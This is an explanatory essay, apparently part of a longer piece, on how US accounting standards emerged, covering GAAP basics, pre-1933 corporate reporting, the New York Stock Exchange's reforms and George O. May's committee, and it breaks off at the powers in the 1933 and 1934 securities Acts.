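# How US accounting standards emerged, 1917–1973, and what their history implies for AI safety criteria

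## What are generally accepted accounting principles, and who decides them?

Generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP, are the rules and conventions that American companies follow in preparing their financial statements. They determine what counts as a sale, when to record a cost, what value a company may put on a factory or an unpaid bill, and how much it must explain in the notes. Federal securities law requires publicly traded companies to follow GAAP. Many private companies do too, usually because their banks ask for it.

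A private organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has written these rules since 1973. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that Congress created in 1934 to police the securities markets. From 1939 to 1973, two part-time committees of the accounting profession wrote the rules, one after the other. Before 1933, companies chose their own accounting methods and often did not disclose which ones they used.

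The main purpose of common rules is comparability, which means that different companies report similar transactions in the same way. An investor choosing between two retailers can then compare the businesses rather than their bookkeeping. This is hard because a year's profit can't simply be counted like the cash in a till.

### The balance sheet, the income statement and depreciation

A balance sheet describes a company at a single date. It lists the assets (cash, stock, buildings, money that customers owe) and the liabilities (loans, unpaid bills, taxes due). The difference between them is the owners' share, which accountants call equity:

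assets − liabilities = equity

An income statement covers a period, normally a quarter or a year, and subtracts expenses from revenue to get profit. It is linked to the balance sheet because any profit that the owners do not take out adds to equity. A decision to value an asset more highly will therefore usually raise profit too, now or later.

Profit also differs from the change in cash. A magazine publisher that receives $120 upfront for a two-year subscription has earned only half of it by the end of the first year. Its accountant records $60 of revenue for that year and shows the other $60 as a liability, because the publisher still owes the reader twelve months of magazines.

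Long-lived equipment raises the same problem on the cost side. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 for a delivery van. Accountants spread that cost over the van's working life, a process called depreciation, because charging it all to the first year would understate that year's profit and overstate profit in later years. If the firm expects the van to last five years and be worth nothing afterwards, it charges $10,000 a year. A rival that expects to use an identical van for ten years charges $5,000. If each firm earns $12,000 a year before this charge, the first reports a profit of $2,000 and the second $7,000.

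Neither firm has lied, because nobody knows in the first year how long a van will last. Accounts contain many similar guesses, such as how many customers will fail to pay, how many products will come back under warranty, and what a lawsuit will cost. An accounting rule can require every firm to depreciate its vans and disclose the method, but any set of rules would still leave firms to judge some things for themselves, including how long a van will last.

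### One sale, two profits

Other differences in profit arise even when all the facts are known, because accountants can defend more than one method of accounting for them.

A shop that starts with $24 in cash buys one unit of a product for $10 and, after the price rises, an identical unit for $14. It then sells one unit for $20. To work out its profit, the shop needs the cost of the unit it sold, but it paid two different prices. Under the "first in, first out" method (FIFO), the shop treats the older unit as the one sold, and under "last in, first out" (LIFO), the newer one, regardless of which unit the customer actually took.

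| | FIFO | LIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of the unit sold | $10 | $14 |
| Profit | $10 | $6 |
| Cash after the sale | $20 | $20 |
| Value of the unit still in stock | $14 | $10 |
| Equity | $34 | $30 |

The cash and the physical events are the same in both columns, but the higher profit is two-thirds larger than the lower. If the shop later sells its second unit for $20 and closes, its total profit is $16 under either method, so the choice affects only when the profit is reported. But most shops restock, and while prices keep rising, the LIFO shop can keep reporting lower profits for decades.

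There is a reasonable case for each method. A defender of LIFO would say that the shop must now pay $14 to refill its shelf, so $4 of the FIFO profit is not really available to spend. A defender of FIFO would answer that most shops sell their oldest goods first, and that LIFO leaves stock on the balance sheet at prices nobody has paid for years. American GAAP still permits both methods, but International Financial Reporting Standards, which most other large economies use, forbid LIFO.

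An accounting method that lowers a company's reported profit can also lower its tax bill, and American tax law generally requires a company that uses LIFO on its tax return to use it in its published accounts as well. Managers therefore have conflicting reasons to care which methods are allowed, since they may want to report low profits to the tax collector and high profits to shareholders. Whoever writes the rules is making choices that can gain some people money and lose it for others.

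### Writing the rules, checking the accounts, enforcing the law

A company's own managers prepare its accounts. Three further jobs surround that work, and people often run them together.

A standard setter, today the FASB, writes the rules. Mondaq's *FASB’s New Fair Value Standard May Bolster Marketability Discounts In Estate Planning* describes a recent example, issued on 9 September 2026. Some investment funds own shares that a contract forbids them to sell for a time. Under the existing rule, a fund ignores that restriction when it values the shares, so it reports the same value as a fund that is free to sell, even though a buyer would pay less for the restricted shares. Critics told the FASB that this could overstate a fund's assets and treat investors unfairly as they joined or left. For annual periods that begin after 15 December 2027, the new standard requires investment companies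 to take the restriction into account, which lowers the reported value of the same shares, and to disclose the size of the discount.

Auditing means checking a company's accounts against the rules. The U.S. Congress defines the audit of a public company as an examination of its financial statements by an independent accounting firm, which then expresses an opinion on them. Auditors have their own standards, separate from GAAP, on matters such as how much evidence to collect and how to stay independent of the client. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these standards for audits of public companies. It also registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them (SEC, 2026). The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and any change to its standards (Ho, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members*).

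The SEC is mainly responsible for enforcing the law. Its staff review company filings, ask for corrections and bring cases. In 2002 the SEC described these reviews as also being one way to spot new accounting problems that might need a standard. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists three cases that show how responsibilities are divided. The SEC acted against an audit partner over violations of GAAP, against an audit firm that had failed to follow the PCAOB's auditing standards, and against an accountant who had broken the rules on independence.

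If the shop with two units were a public company, the standard setter would decide whether it could use LIFO. The auditor would look for the invoices for $10 and $14 and check that one box was still on the shelf. The SEC would step in if the managers had recorded a third box that didn't exist. An auditor who thinks LIFO is a bad method must still accept it because the rules allow it, so a company can pass its audit by following a poor rule correctly.

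One reason people confuse these jobs is that until 1973 practising auditors also dominated the writing of the rules, through committees of their national professional body. That body was called the American Institute of Accountants until 1957 and has been the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) since; "the Institute" refers to it under both names. Its members wrote rules that they then applied to the clients who paid them.

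### From Congress to the SEC to the FASB

In the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, Congress gave federal regulators the power to prescribe accounting methods. The SEC has mostly left the work to private bodies, and in December 1973 it formally recognised the new FASB's standards as authoritative.

For almost thirty years that recognition rested on the SEC's own policy. Then the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting scandals, and the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Act has separate sections for the oversight of auditors and for accounting standards. Section 108, on accounting standards, allows the SEC to recognise a private body's principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets these conditions:

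- It is a private organisation.
- Its trustees serve the public interest, and most of them have had no association with an accounting firm during their service or the two years before it.
- Its money comes from a fee that the Act prescribes.
- It has procedures for dealing promptly, by majority vote, with new accounting problems and changes in business practice.
- It considers the need to keep its standards current, and how far they should converge with international ones.

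The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection. In an April 2003 policy statement, the SEC (2003) found that the FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met the requirements. The Foundation's trustees appoint the FASB's members and oversee its finances. At the time, the FASB had seven full-time members, who generally served a five-year term and could serve one more.

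Section 108 preserves the SEC's authority to set accounting standards itself, even after recognising the FASB, and public companies must follow the FASB's standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise". The Act also does not limit how many private bodies the SEC may recognise, so the FASB has no legal monopoly.

The same policy statement describes softer kinds of influence. The SEC expects the Foundation to notify it before appointing a trustee or board member and to consider its views, but the Foundation makes the final choice. SEC staff refer accounting problems to the FASB and expect timely answers. If the FASB cannot settle a question in the time the SEC will accept, it should say so promptly and help find another solution. The SEC also undertook not to dictate the outcome of any particular project, provided the SEC judges that the result serves to protect investors.

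How independent this leaves the FASB is open to dispute. The SEC wrote in 2003 that it had rarely refused to accept a FASB standard, partly because it respected the board's independence. But the FASB also has good reason to avoid conflict, because it knows the SEC can overrule it. Refusals could be rare for either reason, so their low number doesn't show how independent the board is.

Funding also links the bodies. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) explains that section 109 of the Act allows the standard setter to recover its whole budget through an annual fee. Public companies pay the fee in proportion to their market value, and the SEC reviews it each year. In practice it covers only part of the budget. CFO Dive reported in March 2026 that the SEC had approved a fee 11 per cent below the previous year's $32.8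 million, against budgeted expenses of $55.3 million. The FASB therefore no longer depends on gifts from the accounting firms and companies subject to its rules, but the SEC has a say over its income.

### Pressure on the arrangement in 2025 and 2026

The chain had not changed by early October 2026. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, named oversight of the FASB as one of his office's five priorities and urged the board to strengthen its cost-benefit analysis (*SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). The Foundation still chose the board's leaders. In August 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair* (Cohn, 2026) reported that Salo would take over on 1 July 2027.

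The SEC publicly pressed the FASB in May 2026, when it proposed to let public companies file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins encouraged the FASB to consider changing its standards for interim accounts so that companies would not have to disclose immaterial information. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026) treated this as part of a wider effort to reverse a long fall in the number of listed companies. The SEC usually exerts its influence through requests like this one rather than orders.

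Audit oversight changed much more. A bill that would have ended the PCAOB's funding and moved its work to the SEC failed in 2025, as Journal of Accountancy's *New SEC chair to CPAs back to basics* recounts. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman and three other new members, and cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4 per cent. In March the SEC advertised posts in a new enforcement group for auditing cases. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a possible sign that the SEC meant to take over the lead in disciplining auditors, though the SEC had announced no such plan.

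Congress may make further changes. In 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 23 to send the full House a bill to restructure the SEC, according to the committee's *Financial Services Advances 10 Bills and a Resolution*. The committee's chairman said the bill would strengthen the oversight of public-company audits; his summary did not mention accounting standards. The SEC's independence has also come into question since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. IR Impact's *SEC chief signals fresh scrutiny of reporting regime* (2026) reports that Atkins, when asked whether the SEC was still an independent player, answered that predictable rules should prevail over "politicization". If the White House gained more control over the SEC, the FASB would be affected too, since its standards bind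 public companies only because the SEC recognizes them.

### The main bodies and their dates

- The Institute: the national body of public accountants, under the name American Institute of Accountants until 1957 and AICPA since.
- New York Stock Exchange: reached an agreement with the Institute on accounting principles in 1932.
- SEC, from 1934: the federal regulator with legal power over public companies' accounting.
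- Committee on Accounting Procedure (CAP), 1939–1959: the Institute's first part-time rule-writing committee.
- Accounting Principles Board (APB), 1959–1973: the Institute's second, also part-time.
- Wheat Committee: the seven-member study group under Francis Wheat that recommended replacing the APB in 1972.
- FASB, from 1973: the full-time standard setter, under the Financial Accounting Foundation.
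- PCAOB, from 2002: the overseer of public-company auditors.

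## How did American companies report before 1933?

Before 1933, no federal law specified what financial information American industrial companies had to publish. Their reports usually contained a balance sheet and a statement of profit, but each company decided what to include in them. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Status of GAAP*, companies often left out their sales and the cost of the goods they sold. They also rarely published consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company's figures with those of the companies it controls.

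The economist George Benston later found that, of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, 38 per cent did not disclose their sales and 54 per cent did not disclose their cost of goods sold (cited in Sommer, 1973, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*).

Suppose a company reports a profit of $1 million and no sales figure. If it sold $5 million of goods, it kept 20 cents of every dollar and could survive a bad year. If it sold $50 million, it kept 2 cents, and a rise of about 2 per cent in its costs would wipe out the profit. Managers who withheld sales figures often said that publishing them would help competitors. That was probably true for a company with wide margins, but its shareholders couldn't work out the margin either.

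The lack of consolidated accounts could hide more. If a subsidiary lost $2 million in a year but used cash from earlier profits to pay its parent a $1 million dividend, the parent's own accounts would show $1 million of income, although the group had become $2 million poorer.

### Write-ups, surplus and hidden reserves

Other practices distorted the figures companies did publish. Clikeman's *Darkness* lists three common ones: overvaluing assets, deducting expenses directly from retained earnings, and crowding sales into the last period of the year.

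Retained earnings are past profits that a company has kept. Accountants of the time included them in "surplus", the part of the owners' equity above the nominal value of the shares. Suppose a company earns $3 million from its ordinary business and loses $2 million when it scraps an old factory. It reports a profit of $1 million if it counts the loss as an expense, but $3 million if it subtracts the loss directly from surplus. The balance sheet is the same either way, because surplus ends the year at the same level.

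A company could also increase its surplus without earning anything. If its managers decided that land on the books at $4 million was worth $10 million, they could write up the land and add the $6 million difference to surplus, which gave the company more room to absorb losses. The new value might be right, but readers had no sale to check it against.

Hidden reserves made profits look steadier than they were. In a good year, managers would undervalue inventory or set aside too much for future costs, which lowered the reported profit. In a bad year, they reversed the entry and reported more than the company had earned. Researchers can count how many old annual reports left out sales figures, but they can't measure as precisely how common hidden reserves were, because a well-hidden reserve doesn't show up in the reports.

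Archambault and Archambault (2010) point out in *1920s Financial Reporting* that investors had to analyse companies themselves or rely on rating agencies. Neither approach could recover a figure that the company had not disclosed.

### Audits without agreed rules

Most American public companies had an auditor by 1933. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies up to 1940 for audit statements. They found that the share with an auditor rose from under 30 per cent in 1900 to about 80 per cent in 1933, mostly without any law requiring it.

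The accounting profession had not agreed on which methods were acceptable, so auditors had little basis for objecting to a company's method, and two companies could treat the same transaction differently and both receive a clean audit. One accountant complained in 1909 that lawyers had a Supreme Court to follow, whereas in accounting "it is left to each individual to be a law unto himself". Bourveau and colleagues found that auditors at first vouched for a company's financial position, and shifted towards stating whether its accounts complied with accepted principles only around the time the SEC was created.

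The courts put little pressure on auditors either. An investor who had no contract with the auditor could not sue for ordinary negligence. In the 1920s the audit firm Touche, Niven failed to notice that a client had overstated the money its customers owed it. The resulting case, *Ultramares v. Touche*, left outsiders able to sue only for fraud or gross negligence.

The first official attempt at common rules was meant to help banks reduce their losses from borrowers who defaulted. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board, which oversaw the banking system, published a bulletin called *Uniform Accounting*, which a committee of the Institute had largely drafted. Despite its title, the bulletin left most accounting choices to professional judgement. The Board published a revised version in May 1929, five months before the crash.

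Even a stricter bulletin might not have helped shareholders much. A lender mainly wants to know what a borrower owns and owes, while a shareholder wants to know what the company is likely to earn. The SEC's chief accountant, Blough (1937), recalled that not many years earlier, accounting authorities had called the balance sheet the most important statement. The practices that misled shareholders most, such as charging losses to surplus, affected the income statement.

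### Why the states did not impose order

With rare exceptions, state corporation laws did not require companies to send shareholders audited accounts, or to follow any particular principles if they did, according to Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*. The states could have set such rules, because American companies incorporate under state law. But a strict state risked losing business, because a company could move its legal home to a more lenient one.

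However, some companies published financial statements even where the law was lenient. Archambault and Archambault, in *Financial Reporting among Unregulated Industrial Companies in 1920*, studied the industrial companies in that year's Moody's manual, a reference book for investors. Companies incorporated in Delaware or New Jersey, the two states best known for permissive corporation laws, were more likely to publish a balance sheet and an income statement. So were companies whose shares traded on an exchange and those that had issued shares in the previous three years. The need to raise money from outside investors seems to have encouraged disclosure more than the law of the home state did.

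States also had securities commissions, which administered "blue sky" laws against the sale of worthless securities. Many of these laws were modeled on one that Kansas passed in 1911. Hilke (1984), in *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations*, compared the state laws in force in 1920 with the disclosures Congress required in 1933 and found that several states already required nearly all of them. Kansas and seven states that copied its law went further and required companies to reveal any inside information that might affect the value of an issue.

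These laws were weaker in practice than on paper. New York had no disclosure law of this kind, and companies could easily get around a state commission by selling across state lines. The laws also dealt mainly with new issues, so they did little for shareholders who wanted to follow a company from year to year.

Hilke cites a Commerce Department study prepared for the 1933 congressional hearings. Most of the complaints about state regulation in the study were about the difficulty of catching violators, and none were about relevant financial information being unavailable. Hilke takes this as a sign that disclosure was already extensive. But a company that expected no punishment had less reason to disclose accurately, so the complaints also support the case for a federal law.

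### What the Stock Exchange could demand

The New York Stock Exchange had more influence over large companies than any state commission, because it could refuse to list their shares. It had asked companies for information since 1869, and in 1900 it began negotiating disclosure terms with each company that applied for a listing. In 1910 it closed its Unlisted Department, where shares had traded without a listing agreement, and most of the companies there applied for a listing. It asked for more detailed reports in 1926 and for separate depreciation accounts in 1927.

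Hilke finds that newer and smaller companies complied best, while some large, long-established ones resisted. The Exchange could write tougher terms into new agreements, but companies that had listed earlier could insist on their old ones until the 1934 Act took effect.

Historians disagree about when the Exchange began to require outside audits. Hilke gives 1928. Bourveau and colleagues say it started asking companies to commit to annual audits in April 1932, and Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, date the requirement for newly listed companies to July 1933. Because the Exchange worked through requests and individual agreements, the rule may not have begun on a single date.

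More disclosure did not by itself make companies' accounts comparable. *The Search for Accounting Principles* (Storey, 1964) says the Exchange's concern was the wide variety of accounting methods its listed companies used. The Exchange discussed this problem with the Institute only after the crash, and the accountant George O. May led the talks for the profession.

### The railroads and William Ripley

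Railroads had worked under much stricter rules for a generation. Under a 1906 law, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated them, could prescribe how they kept their books, and its examiners inspected the companies from that year on.

The ICC also designed the form for each railroad's annual report. In 1920 the form covered 591 areas of the business, including depreciation policy, sources of revenue, debts, and detailed lists of physical assets. Even the small Blytheville, Leachville and Arkansas Southern Railroad had to fill it in. Each report became public as soon as the ICC received it.

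The ICC wanted uniform accounts because it regulated freight rates and could not judge whether a rate was fair if every railroad measured its costs differently. No agency set the price of steel or biscuits, so no agency had the same need to see a manufacturer's costs. The railroads show that detailed common accounts were feasible in the United States well before 1933, but they are weaker evidence about what would have suited manufacturers, whose businesses differed from one another far more than railroads did.

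William Ripley, an economist at Harvard University, wanted a federal agency to deal with financial reporting in the rest of industry. In September 1926 he attacked companies' poor reporting in an *Atlantic Monthly* article, "Stop, Look, Listen!", and the next year he expanded the attack in a book, *Main Street and Wall Street*. He urged the Federal Trade Commission, which policed unfair business practices, to "address itself vigorously to the matter of adequate and intelligent corporate publicity".

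The article and the book caused a public stir and alarmed part of the accounting profession, but they led to no federal law. Zeff writes that May feared a government takeover of accounting and began looking for ways to prevent one. In 1926 May's firm, Price, Waterhouse & Co., became the Exchange's accounting adviser. The Exchange turned down the Institute's first offer to collaborate and became more receptive only after October 1929.

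### Did bad accounting help cause the crash?

After 1929, many people thought that poor reporting had contributed to investors' losses. Gilman's *The Decade That Rewrote the Balance Sheet* gives a modern version of this view, in which companies disclosed selectively and new shareholders bought without understanding what they owned, then lost their money when the bubble burst.

Accounting could have helped cause the crash only if companies' reports led investors to pay too much for shares and something then made prices fall when they did. The first condition is plausible, because a company that charged its losses to surplus looked more profitable than it was, and some buyers surely believed the reported profit. But Gilman does not estimate how much such practices raised share prices in general.

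Reporting had improved since 1900, with more audits and tougher listing agreements by the 1920s, so a decline in its quality can't explain the boom. Poor accounts may have made the panic worse, because frightened shareholders had little reliable information to judge whether a share had become cheap. But good accounts don't prevent crashes. American share prices fell by about a fifth in a single day in October 1987, after half a century of compulsory disclosure.

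In the 1934 Act, Congress blamed manipulation and excessive speculation, more than accounting, for sudden swings in share prices, which it said had damaged credit, trade and the banks. But the case for a disclosure law does not depend on whether bad accounts caused the crash, because investors could have needed better ones either way.

### Was a disclosure law necessary?

Seligman (1983), in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System*, found that virtually all critics in the 1930s accepted compulsory disclosure but complained that parts of the 1933 law made it too hard to raise capital. The economist George Stigler made the first serious challenge to compulsory disclosure in 1964.

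Stigler compared the prices of new industrial shares issued in 1923–1928 and in 1949–1955 with the market average over the five years after issue. If the Securities Act of 1933 had protected buyers from overpriced shares, the later group should have done better. Stigler concluded that the law had made no important difference.

Stigler's data contained errors. After correcting them, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman found that the later shares did better in each of the five years. Stigler's own revised figures showed the same in four of the five, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The prices of new shares also varied less in the later period. Stigler thought this was because the SEC had kept risky companies out of the market, while Friend and Herman thought investors now recognised the risks and were less willing to buy.

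Hilke raised the more basic objection that Stigler had no period without compulsory disclosure to compare, because state laws, the ICC and the Exchange already required a great deal in the 1920s. Seligman also rejects Stigler's conclusion, but denies that the states and exchanges had secured adequate disclosure. Benston's count supports Seligman on annual accounts, since more than a third of the companies on the country's main exchange still withheld their sales.

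Benston drew the opposite conclusion from his own figures. In studies of 1969 and 1973, he argued that most listed companies had already disclosed the important facts voluntarily or under their agreements with the Exchange, and that the law had added little. His count let him compare companies that the 1934 Act forced to reveal their sales for the first time with companies that had been doing so for years. If the missing information mattered to investors, the Act should have affected the two groups differently. Benston found no change in the market value of the affected companies that he could attribute to the Act. He also examined share prices around the dates when companies filed annual reports with the SEC, and questioned whether the reports were useful or timely.

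Benston also searched earlier writing for references to fraud and found no evidence that it was more common before the Act than after. Seligman criticised Benston's search method and, in his own review, found much more fraud before the Act. Such counts also depend on what contemporaries called fraud. Insider trading was not illegal in the early 1900s, so a writer of the time might describe it without calling it fraud.

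Sommer, an SEC commissioner defending his own agency, replied to Benston in a speech. He objected that the study covered only one exchange, one year and one type of report. Investors usually learned a company's earnings weeks before it filed the full report, so he did not expect prices to jump on the filing date. He argued that the filing still mattered because managers who knew they would have to file audited figures, and could be liable for them, had reason to be honest in the earlier announcement.

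He also had a more recent example of voluntary disclosure. In 1969 companies told the SEC that it didn't need to require them to break down their results by line of business, because more and more of them were already doing so. The SEC required the breakdown anyway in the forms companies filed with it, but not in their annual reports to shareholders. A later survey looked at 70 companies that had given the SEC a breakdown of their earnings. Only 45 of them included one in the annual report, and only 33 of those breakdowns were similar to the ones given to the SEC.

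### Later tests of Benston's argument

Bourveau and colleagues support Benston on auditing. They estimate that the federal requirement raised the share of public companies with auditors by at most eight percentage points, since about 80 per cent already had them in 1933. They compared companies forced to hire an auditor with those that had chosen to, and found no significant difference in how their market value or the ease of trading their shares changed. They acknowledge that the requirement could have helped every company by making investors trust the whole market, which this comparison would miss. They think this unlikely, partly because shares traded outside the exchanges, which the requirement did not cover, followed similar trends.

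Binz and Graham found a weakness in studies that look only at whether share prices rose. Two companies' shares might both trade at $50 because investors can't tell the companies apart. If better accounts then reveal that one share is worth $60 and the other $40, the average price stays the same. A study of average returns would find no effect, even though the information was very useful to anyone choosing between the shares.

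They therefore measured how strongly prices responded to earnings news, in the three days around each announcement. The measure is the number *b* in this equation:

share return = *a* + *b* × earnings news + other influences

If investors think reported earnings mean little, *b* will be close to zero. The more investors trust them, the further the price will move for the same news.

Binz and Graham used Benston's division to compare companies that had left sales out of their published accounts before the Act with companies that had included them. The two groups had shown no significant difference in *b* before the Act. Afterwards, *b* rose more among the companies that had withheld sales. They also calculated what a trader who knew the results in advance could have earned by buying shares in companies about to report higher earnings and betting against those about to report lower ones. That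 return rose for the companies that had withheld sales and fell for the others, as one would expect if the Act had made the first group's announcements more informative.

This is better evidence than Benston's on whether the law improved the information investors received. It does not settle whether the law was worth having, because the paper lacks adequate data on the law's costs. It cites an estimate that companies spent $1 billion on direct compliance with SEC rules in 1980, about half of what they spent on distributing voluntary disclosures. Indirect costs, such as helping competitors, are much harder to measure.

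The improvement probably came from more than the sales figures. Investors began responding more strongly to earnings immediately, even though companies took several years to comply fully with the requirement to disclose sales. The response also grew more in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. Binz and Graham suggest that the companies that hid their sales also had other reporting faults, which the prospect of enforcement helped correct.

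## Why did the securities laws leave accounting rules to accountants?

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave federal regulators, not accountants, the power to write accounting rules. In 1938 the SEC decided to let the profession take the lead in writing them. By then accountants had a head start of several years, because they had already worked out their own scheme with the New York Stock Exchange.

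### George O. May's committee

The Institute set up a Special Committee on Co-operation with Stock Exchanges in 1930–31. According to Zeff, its members were the senior partners of the six largest audit firms, and its chairman, George O. May, seems to have drafted all its letters to the Exchange's Committee on Stock List. J. M. B. Hoxsey, that committee's full-time assistant, shared the Exchange's concern about the variety of accounting methods, but May opposed making all companies use the same ones.

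The committee began its main letter, dated 22 September 1932, by arguing that people misunderstand balance sheets. William Ripley had compared a balance sheet to an instantaneous photograph of a company. The committee replied that a balance sheet is largely a record of past costs and rests on opinions that may be far from correct. The American Institute of Accountants published the letter in *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934), a pamphlet of the correspondence.

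The committee argued that accountants could not spread the cost of long-lived assets by revaluing every factory each year, because the job would be too big and changes in prices or in the valuers' mood would outweigh the results of the business. Accountants relied on conventions instead, and often had several to choose from. The committee admitted that a company's depreciation charge for a year could vary by 100 per cent or more, depending on which acceptable method the company used.

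Even companies that followed the same convention could report different figures. Most companies valued their inventory at "cost or market, whichever is lower". Suppose a warehouse holds two products that cost $100 each and now have market values of $80 and $130. A company that applies the rule to each product separately values the stock at $180 ($80 plus $100). A company that applies it to the whole warehouse compares a total cost of $200 with a total market value of $210, and reports $200. The letter said that such details often decided whether a company showed a profit or a loss for the year.

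### Consistency or uniformity?

The committee saw two ways to improve matters. One was for an authority to choose detailed rules and make them binding, as the Interstate Commerce Commission had done for the railroads. The committee called the arguments against doing this for industrial companies "overwhelming", but did not give them. Storey says the unhappy experience of the railroads and other regulated utilities had convinced its members to oppose such rules.

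The committee preferred to let each company choose its own methods within broad limits, as long as the company disclosed them and kept to them from year to year. It pointed out that federal income tax law had taken the same approach since 1918. It argued that the precise rules a company followed would be "relatively unimportant" to an investor who was assured of both disclosure and consistency.

The warehouse example shows what the committee feared. If the company values its stock product by product at the start of the year and as a whole at the end, the figure rises from $180 to $200 and adds $20 to profit, although the goods and their prices are the same. Shareholders can't be misled in this way if they know that the company used the same method both times, whichever method it was.

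Storey traces the plan to British company law, which the English-born May knew well. Since 1844 British law had required companies to disclose information but had let them choose their accounting methods. May's committee added a list of accepted principles, which had no British equivalent. Storey thinks the British system without such a list would probably have failed politically in the United States, where by 1930 people generally thought the managers and shareholders of large companies had different interests.

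May's argument is stronger for an investor following one company than for one choosing between several. The letter itself said that a shareholder in a large modern company could rarely change its management, and could act on its accounts only by keeping, buying or selling shares. But an investor thinking of selling one company's shares to buy another's needs to compare the two, and consistency within each company doesn't make their accounts comparable.

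The committee had a partial answer to Hoxsey's worry. It wanted each company's board to adopt a written statement of its accounting methods, file it with the Exchange and give it to any shareholder who asked. The statement would list the company's depreciation rates, its exact method of valuing inventory and the kinds of costs it charged to surplus. This disclosure could help only where readers had enough information to redo the calculations. A reader who knew what a company had paid for its vans, and the rate at which it depreciated them, could recalculate the charge at another company's rate. But a reader who knew only that a shop used FIFO could not work out its profit under LIFO, because that calculation needs the shop's purchase records.

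### The five principles

The broad limits were to come from a short list of principles, which the committee suggested drawing up in consultation with company officials, lawyers and accountants. It offered five that the list would presumably include:

1. A company should not count a profit until it has made a sale. This ruled out reporting a write-up of land as income, and also the less obvious trick of charging ordinary expenses against the write-up. Meat packers and similar businesses, which could not work out the cost of each product, could still value their stock at selling prices.

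2. A company should not use capital surplus to spare its income statement a cost. Capital surplus is surplus that did not come from earnings, such as money that shareholders paid above the nominal value of their shares. Suppose a factory stands on the books at $10 million and has ten years left. If the company writes off $6 million of this against capital surplus, its depreciation falls from $1 million to $400,000 a year and its profits look $600,000 a year better. The $6 million never appears as an expense in any year. The committee allowed an exception for companies that were in effect reorganising, if their shareholders knew the facts and formally approved.

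3. Profits that a subsidiary earned before its parent bought it are not the parent's profits. Otherwise a company could pay $10 million for a business with $3 million of past profits in the bank, take out the $3 million as a dividend and report it as income, when it had only recovered part of the price.

4. A company should not treat dividends on its own shares as income. If it has bought back some of its shares and then pays a dividend on them, it is paying itself.

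5. A company should show separately what its officers, employees and affiliated companies owe it. Under a general heading such as "accounts receivable", a loan to the company's president looks the same as a customer's unpaid bill.

These rules addressed real abuses, but none specified which depreciation method to use or how to apply "cost or market", the two examples the letter had used to show how far results could differ. Storey stresses that the committee meant the five rules as examples rather than a complete statement. In 1964 he noted that the authoritative statement of principles had still not appeared.

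### What the Exchange adopted

In January 1933 the Exchange's president, Richard Whitney, sent the five principles to all listed companies. He asked companies that had auditors to get letters from the auditors answering six questions. Three concerned the scope of the audit. The others asked whether the accounts presented the company's position fairly, whether the company had applied its accounting methods consistently, and whether those methods conformed to accepted practice and to the five principles.

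Nine leading audit firms replied jointly, assuming that the Exchange wanted to know whether companies followed practices with "substantial authority back of them". They warned that a "yes" would not mean that all their clients used the same methods, or even that the auditor would have chosen those methods himself. The SEC adopted a very similar test five years later.

Most companies that regularly employed auditors replied to Whitney. In October, the New York Stock Exchange (1933) issued Hoxsey's report on the replies. The report found very general acceptance of the five principles and concluded that every listed company should now follow them, or at least tell its shareholders and the Exchange about any departure.

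The correspondence supports both 1932 and 1933 as dates for the Exchange's audit requirement. In 1932 the Exchange asked applicants for a listing to promise future audits, and in 1933 it required them to include audited accounts in the application itself. It generally exempted railroads.

The committee's most lasting success was a new form of audit report. It wanted auditors to sign a "report" rather than a "certificate", and to include the words "in our opinion", because accounts were largely matters of judgement. The auditor stated in the first paragraph that they had tested records, questioned staff and reviewed the company's methods, but had not audited its transactions in detail. The auditor then gave an opinion in the second paragraph that the accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting consistently maintained by the Company", its position and results.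 The Exchange approved this wording on 18 January 1934, after the Controllers Institute, a body of company accounting officers, had suggested a small change.

Blough (1967), in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States*, called the phrase "accepted principles of accounting" the forerunner of "generally accepted accounting principles". May later recalled that the committee had searched dictionaries before choosing the grander word "principle" over "rule", and that by "principle" it meant a guide to action, not a fundamental truth. But a reader of the new audit report could reasonably suppose that the auditor had compared the company's accounts with an agreed body of principles, although no such body existed apart from the five examples.

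The Exchange never carried out the plan for each company to publish its methods. Blough thought this was probably because the SEC soon made listed companies disclose their methods on the matters it considered important, in documents anyone could inspect, which in his view achieved the committee's aim. May was less satisfied, and shortly before his death he complained that auditors were using the report's wording for companies whose methods no outsider could discover. The committee had designed the wording only for listed companies that had disclosed their methods. Blough and May were partly talking about different companies, since the SEC's requirements did not apply to private businesses whose auditors used the wording.

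### The powers in the 1933 and 1934 Acts

While the committee and the Exchange were still corresponding, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933. It required a company that wanted to sell new securities to the public to file a registration statement with a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement, in whatever form and detail the regulator prescribed. Section 19(a) also let the regulator prescribe the accounting methods behind the figures. The Federal Trade Commission held these powers for the first year.

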